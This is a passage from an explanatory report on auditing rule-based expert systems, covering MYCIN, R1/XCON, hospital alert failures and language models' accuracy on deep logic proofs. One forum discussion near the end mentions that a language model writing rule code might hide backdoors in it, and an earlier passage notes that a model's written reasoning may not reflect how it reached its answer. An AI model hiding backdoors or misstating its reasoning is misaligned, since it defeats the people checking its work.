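An auditor can check the steps to see whether the conclusion follows from the rules. If it follows but is wrong, the auditor can use the tree to find the fault. Suppose app uses lib only in its test suite, and app's developer complains that the revoked key harms nobody. The auditor starts at the top of the tree and looks for a false statement with only true statements directly below it. affected(app) is false in the sense the developer cares about, while depends_on(app, lib) and affected(lib) are both true. R2 is the rule to fix, because it led from true conditions to a false conclusion. If depends_on(app,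 lib) had been false, the fault would have been in the data.

This search follows the soundness proof in reverse, and it always succeeds. The auditor moves from each false statement to a false statement below it until there are none below, and ends at either a false fact or a faulty rule. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts do something similar with MYCIN. An expert judged whether a diagnosis was right, tracked down the errors behind a wrong one, and changed, deleted or added rules.

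An auditor may also want to know what would change the answer. Removing any of the three given facts would remove affected(app), because this is its only derivation. If app also depended on key directly, affected(app) would remain even after removing depends_on(lib, key). A change removes a conclusion only if it breaks every derivation of it, so one derivation tree is not enough to show which changes would do that.

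Rerunning an inference engine shows how changing an assumption or a rule affects its conclusions. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users switch off an assumption or a rule and, before they confirm the change, lists the conclusions it would alter. The system handles rules with exceptions, so an argument for a conclusion can defeat an argument against it. Its version of *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball, has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, which produce 77 arguments and 24 attacks between them. Recomputing everything takes milliseconds. If a user switches on an assumption about equity, the conclusion that the two men should split the proceeds changes from "absent" to "undecided".

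### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

Physicians could respond to MYCIN's questions with questions of their own. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1984) describes two commands for this. WHY gives the goal behind the current question and the rule that connects them, and repeating it moves up to the next goal. HOW moves down from a statement to whatever established it.

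In one example, MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. A second WHY shows that the program needs the category to identify the organism, using Rule 003. The physician then asks how the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and it cites Rule 027, which concluded this with a certainty of 0.8. For another condition, that the organism is gram-negative, the program cites the physician's answer to question 11.

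MYCIN could explain its advice because it kept a history tree, with a node for each goal. The node recorded whether the program had asked the user or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. Templates turned the rules into English. All the rules were built from only 60 basic functions, so new rules usually needed no new templates. The explanations therefore came from the same rules that produced the advice, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

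MYCIN's explanation routines did not read the code of its interpreter. Programmers had built their own understanding of how the interpreter worked into each routine, so a change to the interpreter could have made the explanations wrong even if no rule had changed.

### Provenance and "why not?" questions

In databases, why-provenance explains a surprising row in a query result by listing the sets of input facts, called witnesses, that each suffice to produce it. The only witness for affected(app) contains depends_on(app, lib), depends_on(lib, key) and revoked(key). A witness leaves out the order of the steps, but an auditor can use it to see which source records to verify.

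An answer can have a huge number of witnesses. In the previous section's example, a package sits above 20 layers of two libraries each. If someone revokes one library in the bottom layer, each path from the package down to that library gives a witness of 21 facts, and there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 such paths. Any one witness establishes the conclusion, but undoing it by removing dependencies requires breaking every path.

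Provenance can also reveal differences between systems that give the same answers. In one of Salas's tests, an ordinary retrieval system and a version with his recording layer both chose the expected action every time, but they differed in whether they cited records that did not govern the decision.

Explaining why a program did not reach a conclusion is harder than explaining why it did, because it means ruling out every possible derivation instead of showing one. According to Scott and colleagues, MYCIN found all the rules that could have produced the conclusion and explained why each had failed. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found only Rule 033, which it had never tried because the organism was not round. The user then had to ask how it knew the organism's shape. MYCIN gave a longer answer when a user asked how it had used one organism's response to oxygen. It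 listed three rules that had used this information, five that had failed because of it, and nine more that could have used it but had not succeeded.

Even a complete list of rules doesn't show which rules are missing. MYCIN could explain why Rule 033 failed, but it couldn't show that the case needed a rule nobody had written.

If the engine refuses to let app be published under R3, the short tree above explains why. If it grants permission, the reason is that app is *not* affected, so an auditor has to confirm that nothing app depends on, at any depth, has been revoked. For the package on top of 20 layers, that means checking 41 objects and 78 dependencies. Permissions are therefore harder to check than refusals, and security auditors usually worry more about wrongly granted permissions.

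The auditor can avoid repeating the engine's search, however, if the engine supplies a list of all affected objects. The auditor then checks that the list contains every revoked object and that applying R2 to it adds nothing. Any list that passes both checks contains the whole least fixed point, so if app is not on the list, app is not affected.

### Checking the rules before the system runs

Some mistakes are visible in the rules themselves, before anyone runs a case. Suwa and colleagues defined four kinds of these mistakes. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a program called CHECK and adds circular rules and several other kinds.

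| Problem | Meaning | Example with the release rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules succeed in the same situation with incompatible results | A new rule forbids publishing anything without a maintainer, while R3 allows it |
| Redundancy | Two rules succeed in the same situation with the same result | Someone enters R1 twice |
| Subsumption | Two rules have the same result, but one has extra conditions | "X is affected if X is revoked and X is a key" |
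| Missing rule | A situation needs a result and no rule gives one | No rule covers what to do with an unreviewed package |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its own starting condition | R2, which has "affected" on both sides |

Suwa and colleagues wrote their checker for ONCOCIN, which advised Stanford physicians on cancer patients in experimental treatment programmes. The checker groups the rules that set the same value in the same context, lists every combination of their conditions, and looks for combinations covered by too many rules or by none.

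The worked example concerns the dose of one drug, after someone had added one rule and deleted another. Seven rules depended on three conditions with two values each, so there were eight combinations. The checker found a conflict in one combination and a redundancy in another, and two combinations had no rule. As a result, the system had no dose to recommend for patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose and who were not in their first cycle after significant radiation.

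The method becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, also note that the checker ignores circular rules and compares rules only one pair at a time. If A implies B, B implies C, and A implies C, the third rule is redundant, but the checker misses this because finding it requires looking at all three rules together. A later program, KB-Reducer, could find such cases by working out the minimal sets of inputs that establish each conclusion.

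Preece and colleagues emphasise that these checks find signs of possible errors. A rule may look redundant because its author forgot a condition, and deleting it would then be the wrong fix. Circularity can be deliberate, as it is in R2. Finding a conflict can also require knowledge that the rules don't contain. For example, a checker can detect that "male" and "pregnant" are incompatible only if someone has declared them so.

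False alarms can still be useful. The ONCOCIN checker once suggested that a rule was missing for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense. When the developers discussed it, they realised that several yes-or-no conditions were different values of a single condition.

### Local edits with distant effects

A regression test reruns a stored case after a change and compares the result with the saved answer. EMYCIN, the reusable framework derived from MYCIN, already had this feature. According to Suwa and colleagues, EMYCIN also explained why the system had reached wrong conclusions and missed the right ones.

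R3 shows why such tests matter. Suppose someone compiling a report on abandoned software adds a rule that a package is affected if it has no maintainer. A small library called pad has no maintainer, and 10,000 reviewed packages depend on it, mostly through other packages. R2 now marks all of them as affected, and R3 no longer allows anyone to publish them. The person who added the rule may never have looked at R2 or R3.

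A typing error can have the opposite effect. If someone writes R1 with the conclusion "afected", the engine never finds an affected object, and R3 allows every reviewed package. Preece and colleagues give a similar example with a misspelt "professor". A static check catches this kind of error because no other rule uses the misspelt word and nobody has declared it as a final result.

A redundant rule can cause wrong answers when the rules that imply it change. Suppose a programmer adds a shortcut for speed: X is affected if X depends on Y and Y is revoked. It changes no answers, since R1 and R2 already imply it. If a colleague later narrows R2 to ignore libraries used only in tests, the shortcut still applies to those libraries, so packages that use a revoked library only in tests remain blocked.

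A stored test case in which a revoked key blocks app would catch the misspelling but not the new rule about maintainers. A more thorough test runs the old and new rules over the entire registry and compares the results. If the engine is deterministic, every difference must come from the edit, and the 10,000 lost permissions would show up before the new rule took effect. The comparison covers only the facts in the registry at the time. Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee that a rule base is fully debugged.

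Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that MYCIN's developers had thought of rules as modular and independently changeable. By the late 1970s, they were coming to see from experience that people have to design and maintain a rule base as a whole.

### Missing reasons and hidden strategy

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON, but the rules turned out to be poor teaching material. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he argues that they left out the reasons for believing them and the strategy for using them.

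His best-known example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. In answer to WHY, MYCIN could print the rule but not explain it further. The omission matters in unusual cases. A physician who knows the reason will break the rule if only tetracycline can treat a fatal infection, because discoloured teeth are better than death. Wallis and Shortliffe mention another rule, which recommends combining two drugs without stating that they work better together.

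Clancey found that the certainty factor, the number in a causal rule, usually combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. Someone who reads "0.4" in such a rule cannot tell how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects caution.

MYCIN's strategy was hidden in the order of its rules and of the conditions within them. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, because the people who wrote it assumed that children are not alcoholics, but the rule treated age as a condition like any other. When several rules applied to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in the order in which people had entered them, so often the only reason it asked one question before another was how the rules were numbered.

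These gaps also made the rules harder to change. The developers who rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, a version with an explicit strategy, needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what the rules were for.

Clancey's argument implies that an audit can establish only whether the system followed its rules. His point about strategy applies less to Datalog than to MYCIN, where the order of the rules determined which questions the physician had to answer and when.

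Writing down the reasons for each rule helps, but the reasons do not prove the rule correct. Clancey later concluded that people can construct any number of justifications for or against a rule as circumstances change. He preferred to record a design rationale, including what was wrong with the previous version. He also came to think that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on its users' practices as well as its design.

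### Large rule bases and short derivations

A separate problem is that large rule sets are hard to understand as a whole. Anyone can predict what R1 to R3 will do by reading them, but nobody can do that with 5,000 interacting rules, even if each one is clear and comes with a good reason. If transparency means a person can grasp the whole system, a very long rule list may have no advantage over a small neural network. Preece and colleagues accept part of this argument. They want programs to check large rule bases because, they say, people can't be expected to do it reliably by hand. Better displays help somewhat. ONCOCIN's engineers and physicians found the checker's tables much easier to interpret than a list of individual rules.

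The usual reply is that an auditor rarely needs to understand the whole system. The derivation of affected(app) applies rules three times and would be just as short in a rule base with 5,000 other rules. A person contesting one decision can read its derivation and ignore the other rules. This is an advantage over a neural network, in which most or all of the parameters may contribute to each answer.

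But some derivations are long. For example, a derivation under the earlier pass(v) formula needs a branch for every dependency. For the package above 20 layers of libraries, the full tree contains more than two million "pass" statements. Even if the engine stores each distinct statement only once, the auditor still has to check 41.

Systems that add up evidence have a similar problem, because every contributing rule is part of the explanation. In a case from Scott and colleagues, the physician gave a certainty of 0.3 that an organism was *E. coli*, and three rules raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74. Each rule had its own conditions, some of which rested on further rules, and removing any of the three would have changed the final number. Rules with exceptions also add counter-arguments, and replies to them, to the explanation. ABDA-NL keeps its explanations manageable by showing only the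 counter-arguments that affect the outcome.

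## What deployed rule systems have shown

MYCIN could show a physician which rules had produced its advice, but the advice could still be medically unsound. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the quality of the advice by having outside specialists rate MYCIN's prescriptions alongside those of physicians.

### MYCIN's blinded evaluation

A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The task was to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism.

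Each case had ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN and one was the treatment the patient had received. The other eight came from five faculty specialists in infectious diseases at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. These eight people worked from the same written summary as MYCIN, could consult any textbook, and had no time limit.

Eight specialists at other institutions then rated the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. They first wrote down what they would have prescribed, then marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. With eight raters and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

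| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most raters accepted the prescription (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
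| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, but the ten included the student. The results support the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists for this one disease, but they don't show that it was better.

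The top score was only 65% partly because the raters disagreed. In one case most of them agreed with MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs, but two rated it unacceptable. MYCIN's prescriptions did not get majority approval in three cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin alone where many raters wanted two drugs. The physicians who had treated the patients tended to prescribe too many drugs. They gave two or three in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

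Despite this result, MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. The test left out most of what clinical use would require. Someone had already examined the patients, ordered the laboratory work and written a detailed summary, so nobody measured whether a busy physician would answer MYCIN's questions. The raters judged the prescriptions rather than patient outcomes. Yu and colleagues listed the program's acceptability to physicians, its effect on patient care, its cost and its legal implications as open questions.

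One of MYCIN's advantages was that its developers kept adding findings from new journal articles. In one case, it helped that the rules covered a drug combination that no textbook yet recommended. This upkeep had to continue, or the program would have fallen behind the specialists.

### R1 at Digital Equipment

The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation regularly used R1, which it called XCON, to check customers' orders for VAX-11/780 computers. An order typically had about 90 components. R1 added any that were missing and worked out where each one went. For example, one "master" tape drive could control up to seven "slave" drives. If an order had more slaves than that, R1 added a part that turned one of them into a master. Technicians assembled the computer from the diagrams R1 printed.

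McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that the facts about individual components were comparatively easy to collect when he built the system. Digital sold 420 components for the VAX, each with about eight relevant properties, for a total of more than 3,300 pieces of information. The rules for combining the components were much harder to collect, because nobody had written most of them down.

McDermott spent five or six days learning from Digital's experts and read two manuals. He asked the experts what to do for each subtask, then pressed them for exceptions until they assured him he had everything. After four months he had a version of R1 with fewer than 200 rules about configuration. It handled simple orders but made many mistakes on complex ones. The experts would look at him strangely and ask how R1 could have done that. The conditions he had missed usually seemed obvious once someone explained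 them.

Researchers call this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The experts were willing to share their knowledge, but they could not list the exceptions on demand. McDermott suspected that they could recall a condition only when they saw a case that violated it. He therefore spent the next four months showing them R1's mistakes. When they found one, he copied the responsible rule and added the missing condition to the copy. The number of configuration rules grew to 480. Another 292 did general work such as counting parts and printing the diagrams, for a total of 772.

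In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its rules. McDermott corrected the rules and ran the orders again, and R1 configured all of them correctly. The rerun is weak evidence of how R1 would handle new orders, because he had just corrected the rules to fit these. The more than 300 orders that followed are more informative: experts accepted all but nine of the configurations, or about 97%.

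McDermott also counted how often each rule fired on 20 sample orders, leaving out the printing rules. Nearly a third fired on every order, and another third never fired. A test on a few dozen typical orders can therefore miss a mistake in a rule for an unusual combination of parts. McDermott expected 200 orders to trigger almost every rule, but he hadn't tried it.

### The cost of keeping R1 correct

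R1 had been in regular use since January 1980, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. In his 1980 technical report, McDermott called refining and extending such a system "quite easy" because R1 divided its task into subtasks with about eight rules each, and the side effects of a change rarely spread beyond one subtask.

R1 needed a description of every new product, and often new or modified rules, so Digital had to set up procedures to control these changes. The company could not simply keep running the system that the university had delivered. It needed its own staff, trained in both expert systems and getting knowledge out of experts. The rules were also hard to read. They were written in OPS4, a predecessor of OPS5, and McDermott admitted that they looked only remotely like their English equivalents. Anyone who didn't know the language needed a translator.

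A university teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, reports that R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy and estimated savings of $25 million a year. It adds that Digital needed expensive rewriting to get the system working again. The page does not name its sources, so these figures are only a rough guide. If they are right, R1 got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong, and its accuracy was about the same as in 1980. A likely reason it did not improve is that much of the work on the rules went into keeping up with new products.

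### Hospital alerts that failed silently

Hospitals eventually adopted rule-based advice in a simpler form than MYCIN. According to the review *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025), most computer-based clinical decision support still consists of rule-based expert systems that display alerts. An alert might remind a physician to order a test or warn that two drugs interact.

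In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the actual count with the prediction of a statistical model based on the periods when the alert worked.

| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
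|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 missed alerts | More than 3 years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule by accident | 176,708 missed alerts | 850 days | Graphs of past alerts |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Complaints from users |
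| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A separate drug-classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Complaints from users |

The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was smaller. The study did not measure whether anyone came to harm.

Amiodarone is a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. The rule called for a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the code in the rule.

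At first this made no visible difference. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so they still triggered the alert. New patients had the new code, but the alert was not due for them until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. In February 2013, one of the investigators tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

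The team then graphed all 201 active alerts, and the lead-test alert for two-year-olds stood out. It had almost stopped appearing in 2009 and returned in 2011, while similar alerts for children of other ages had continued normally. Someone had added conditions for the patient's gender and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Someone later removed them, and the alert was working again before anyone investigated the failure.

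The antiplatelet alert is a real case of the problem with negation as failure. Its rule recommended a drug such as aspirin if a patient had coronary artery disease and was *not* already taking an antiplatelet drug. The rule relied on another service for the list of antiplatelet drugs. After a server restart, that service returned an empty list. The rule therefore classed every patient with coronary artery disease as not taking an antiplatelet drug, including those who were taking aspirin. Nobody had changed the rule, and it could not detect that the list was empty because of a fault.

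Users complained almost immediately about the extra alerts but not about the missing ones. A physician who sees an absurd alert can ask for the reason, as MYCIN's users could with the WHY command, but has nothing to ask about when an alert fails to appear.

### Similar failures at other hospitals

The Boston team also surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 11 reported four or more a year. Asked how they had found the problems, 24 mentioned reports from users and nine mentioned testing. None was totally confident that they caught every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and self-selected, so it shows only that the problem was not unique to Boston.

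Later studies found similar problems. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, studied a purchased record system, whereas Boston's was built in-house. They traced all the malfunctions they found to errors in managing the knowledge behind the alerts. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found the same patterns across organisations, including changed codes, software upgrades and rules that were badly designed from the start.

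Some errors are mistakes about what belongs in a category. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions involving the way a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body, so a skin cream might count as if the patient had swallowed a tablet. Some of these mistakes produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

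A rule can also stop being useful while the software stays the same. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic. One of them warns that a patient is not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. In April 2023, staff suddenly began overriding it much more often. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it, but around that time the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The alert also interrupted nurses and physicians, although its original purpose was to help infection-control administrators.

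Al Wahsh and colleagues call any alert with an undesired result a "malfunction", so their findings are not directly comparable with the failures in Boston. Still, they show how much of an alert system's output people ignore. Nearly half of all overrides came from 11 of the 1,500 alerts. Staff took no action on 98% of the alerts about suicidal thoughts in hospital patients. One reason was that the alert could be triggered by a diagnosis such as depression on a patient's problem list, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else.

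### Inspectable rules and inspected rules

For 850 days, anyone with access to the lead-test rule could have seen that it checked whether a toddler smoked, but nobody looked. A rule base can make inspection possible, but a hospital with hundreds of working alerts has little reason to reread a particular one.

Reading the amiodarone rule would not have been enough to find the fault, because its logic was correct and "40" looks no more suspicious than "7099". A reader also had to know that the code had changed in another part of the software. The antiplatelet rule was itself correct, and the fault was entirely in the data it received.

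The hospital also had trouble finding out what its rules had been. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a log, but the log had no entry for the lead-test rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the changes. The investigators had to restore backup tapes from before and after the failure and compare the two versions. Even though the rules were readable, the investigators could not have audited them for that period without the tapes.

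Wright, Hickman and colleagues recommend rerunning tests on all rules after any change, having someone other than a rule's author test it, and monitoring the number of alerts. Interviewees in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* mention another safeguard, running new alerts invisibly at first to check how often and how accurately they fire.

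Programs can do some of the monitoring. Kassakian and colleagues tried statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a count leaves its normal range. It was suitable for 154 rules, or 68% of those they examined. On past data, it detected 95% of the malfunctions, but only 29% of its alarms were genuine. This method can be used on any system that produces alerts, including a learned model whose parameters nobody can read. The graphs that exposed the lead-test failure did not require a readable rule either. Readability helped afterwards, when the investigators wanted to know what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

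### Missing comparison groups

MYCIN's evaluation compared the rule-based system with people on the same cases. The evidence about R1 and hospital alerts includes no such comparison, which limits the conclusions it can support.

We would need the error rate of Digital's human configurers on similar orders to know whether R1, at 97% accuracy, improved on them. McDermott does describe R1's diagrams as far more detailed than those the experts produced. The estimated savings of $25 million depend on what Digital would have spent without R1. It might have hired more configurers, simplified its products or written a different program. The teaching page reports that Digital did try a conventional program and failed, but one failed attempt doesn't establish that rules were the only workable method.

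The studies of alerts have the opposite bias, since they start from failures. They leave out alerts that worked for years and failures that nobody has discovered. They can show how rules fail and that some failures last for years, but not whether patients would have been better off with no alerts, or with a learned model controlling when alerts appear. A learned model could also go wrong if a drug's code changed, and it might be harder to repair. Settling the question would require a trial that assigned similar wards or clinics to different systems and followed the patients.

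Survivorship bias also affects the published evidence, because people write more often about systems that became famous, such as MYCIN and R1, than about projects that companies abandoned after six months.

### Cyc and the limits of hand-written knowledge

R1 needed 480 rules to configure one model of computer, built from a few hundred parts that a single company had designed and catalogued. Everyday knowledge has no such catalogue. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by having people enter common-sense facts and rules in a logical language, and the work continued for decades.

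It is hard to see how a project like this could be finished. McDermott's experts forgot exceptions in a field where they worked every day and where a wrong configuration soon came to light. Someone writing rules about all of ordinary life has far more exceptions to remember and fewer ways to find the missing ones. Cyc's defenders can reply that a knowledge base need not be complete to be useful, and Belle and Marcus take roughly this view. They suggest that ideas from Cyc could help make generative models trustworthy, though they don't propose it as a complete AI system. They base the suggestion on a 2023 article that Marcus wrote with Lenat, so it isn't an outside assessment.

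Missing knowledge makes rule-based systems brittle. They can work well on the cases their authors expected and fail badly on cases just outside them. When the software upgrade in Boston went wrong, the system recommended a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy. The fault was in the program, not the rules, but a person would have immediately seen that the advice was absurd. The system had no general knowledge of infants that could have blocked the advice. R1 had milder gaps of the same kind. It had no information about the room where a computer would stand, so it laid out the equipment in a straight line and could not determine the length of some cables.

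Raw images are harder still. Belle and Marcus give the example of a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white picture. Recording one such picture takes only 256 true-or-false facts, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible pictures, and nobody can write rules that pick out those showing a face. Belle and Marcus conclude that a purely expert-written system is unlikely to succeed with this kind of data unless it uses neural networks to process it.

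MYCIN and R1 avoided the problem because people prepared their inputs. A physician described the patient in answers that MYCIN could process, and a salesperson translated the customer's needs into a list of part numbers for R1. The systems' good results are evidence that rules work on tidy inputs, but they don't establish who or what will produce those inputs.

### Could an interpretable expert system be general?

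Language models might reduce the labour of writing rules. A forum post from the time of GPT-4, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, proposes having a model write an expert system and then using that system instead of the model. People could check the system without trusting the model that wrote it, as they can with a derivation or a mathematical proof. Most people couldn't check a chess move this way, because only a strong player can judge one.

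The post applies this to medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they cannot try every possible question or understand all of the model's parameters. If the model writes a readable rule base, they may be able to prove that no input leads to that recommendation. This would be easy for simple rules, because the engine can't recommend homeopathy if no rule has it in its conclusion. Such a proof could not show that the engine always recommends the right treatment.

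One of several objections from commenters was that writing an expert system with general intelligence would require general intelligence, so the method would not help anyone build such an AI safely. The post's author agreed with the premise but replied that the aim was to get a system people could check, even if they could not check the AI that wrote it, rather than to avoid powerful AI. The author conceded that the model writing the code would have to be cooperative enough not to hide backdoors in it, but thought this would be easier to ensure than the safety of an independent agent.

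The same commenter doubted that a readable version of intelligence exists, because brains and neural networks, the only known examples of general intelligence, are both large and messy, and no expert system has come close. The author replied that, if so, attempts to fully interpret neural networks must fail too. That is a fair answer to someone counting on interpretability research, but it gives no reason to expect either approach to succeed.

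Another commenter asked for a difficult task on which an expert system would be more robust than a small neural network trained on GPT-4's answers. For tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, this commenter expected a large collection of special-case rules to break on unusual inputs, and thought transparency would only help explain the failures afterwards. The author had no example but argued that the main obstacle to building expert systems had always been labour. A large team took four years to build IBM's question-answering system Watson, whereas a fleet of language models might do the equivalent of 1,000 years of programming in a weekend.

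R1's history suggests that this reply leaves out much of the work. McDermott had more difficulty discovering conditions that experts could not state until they saw a mistake than writing the rules down, and six experts then had to check the output order by order. A language model may have picked up many such conditions from its training text, but people would still have to find out which ones it had missed. The hospital alerts also show that a thoroughly checked rule base can become wrong when a code or a policy changes. A fleet of models could help by continually rewriting the rules, but people would have to keep checking the changes.

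The discussion moved towards a compromise. One participant used chess to argue that some knowledge has no deeper explanation than "on average, this works well". A program could still combine an ordinary search procedure with a small neural network that judges positions, and language models could write 1,000 readable functions to detect features such as a well-protected king. The network would then do less, leaving less of it to interpret. The post's author accepted that some unreadable parts would probably be necessary, but saw no problem with rules of thumb as long as people could understand each one, since human advice often takes this form.

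Belle and Marcus give AlphaGeometry as one example of a hybrid. This Google DeepMind system combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine to solve olympiad geometry problems. The combination suits geometry well because the engine's rules are stable and its inputs are already formal, whereas hospital rules change and their inputs have to be formalized first.

Belle and Marcus also acknowledge that hybrids are more complicated to build and that there is no standard way to build them. Some designs use rules only during training, to penalise a network for breaking them, and the trained network may still break them. There is evidence that networks can learn different properties from the ones the designers intended. The rules in such a design are readable but no longer control the output, so inspecting them gives no assurance about what the system will do. Belle and Marcus consider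 the neuro-symbolic approach probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and they warn against treating it as a magic solution for trustworthiness.

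## How language models do on explicit rules

When researchers test a language model on explicit rules, they put all the facts and rules it needs in the prompt, so a wrong answer can't be caused by a missing fact or a bad rule.

Two early tests, RuleTaker (2020) and ProofWriter (2021), asked models questions about small sets of rules and facts. According to Al-Negheimish and colleagues, ProofWriter's proofs were at most five steps deep, and models of the time already had more trouble with the deeper ones.

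### Deep proofs in PROLONG

PROLONG, a benchmark by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, goes to depth 22, where depth is the number of rules on the longest branch of the proof. In their depth-4 example, the question p(o1, o2) leads to q(o2, o1), with the arguments swapped, then to t(o1), u(o1) and v(o1), which is a fact. No predicate has more than one rule, so the model never has to choose between rules or backtrack. Each program comes with a provable question and an unprovable one, and the generator makes the unprovable one by altering a single fact.

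Depth understates the work a proof takes, because most rules have several conditions and each condition adds a branch. A complete proof that establishes every predicate once has a median of about 230 goals at depth 10, 4,255 at depth 20 and 5,604 at depth 22. At depth 22, the rules and facts take up about 62,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

The researchers tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All did well on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most were close to chance (50%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 before falling to 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. SWI-Prolog solves even the largest problems in about half a second.

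Most of the models' errors were answers of "unprovable" to questions that had a proof. As the problems got deeper, several models gave this answer more often, whether or not a proof existed. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "unprovable" to 97 of the 100 provable questions and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so its "unprovable" answers were wrong slightly more often than right.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues call this a conservative bias. That fits their example of a company policy, where employees may use a system only if the rules prove they are allowed to, so a missed proof only locks someone out. But under R3 in the release rules, missing a proof of affected(app) would let app be published, which isn't conservative. This is the case a software registry would worry about, and PROLONG doesn't test it because it has no rules with "not".

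### Output limits, tools and newer models

The researchers capped each model's output at 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. At depth 22, the 64,000-token cap allows about 11 tokens per goal, barely enough to write each goal once. The Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

The cap doesn't directly explain the other models' failures. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. That is less than four tokens per goal at depth 22, so they usually can't have written out a complete proof. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might improve accuracy, but it would help these four models only if they wrote more.

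The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and the paper mentions no tools, so the models appear to have worked unaided. The problems were already in Prolog, so a model that could run Prolog would have had a much easier task. The depths at which accuracy falls may already be out of date, since the eight models don't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

### Separating depth from length

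In PROLONG, deeper proofs come with longer prompts, and the correlation is so strong (r = 0.97) that the main results can't separate the effects of proof depth and prompt length on errors.

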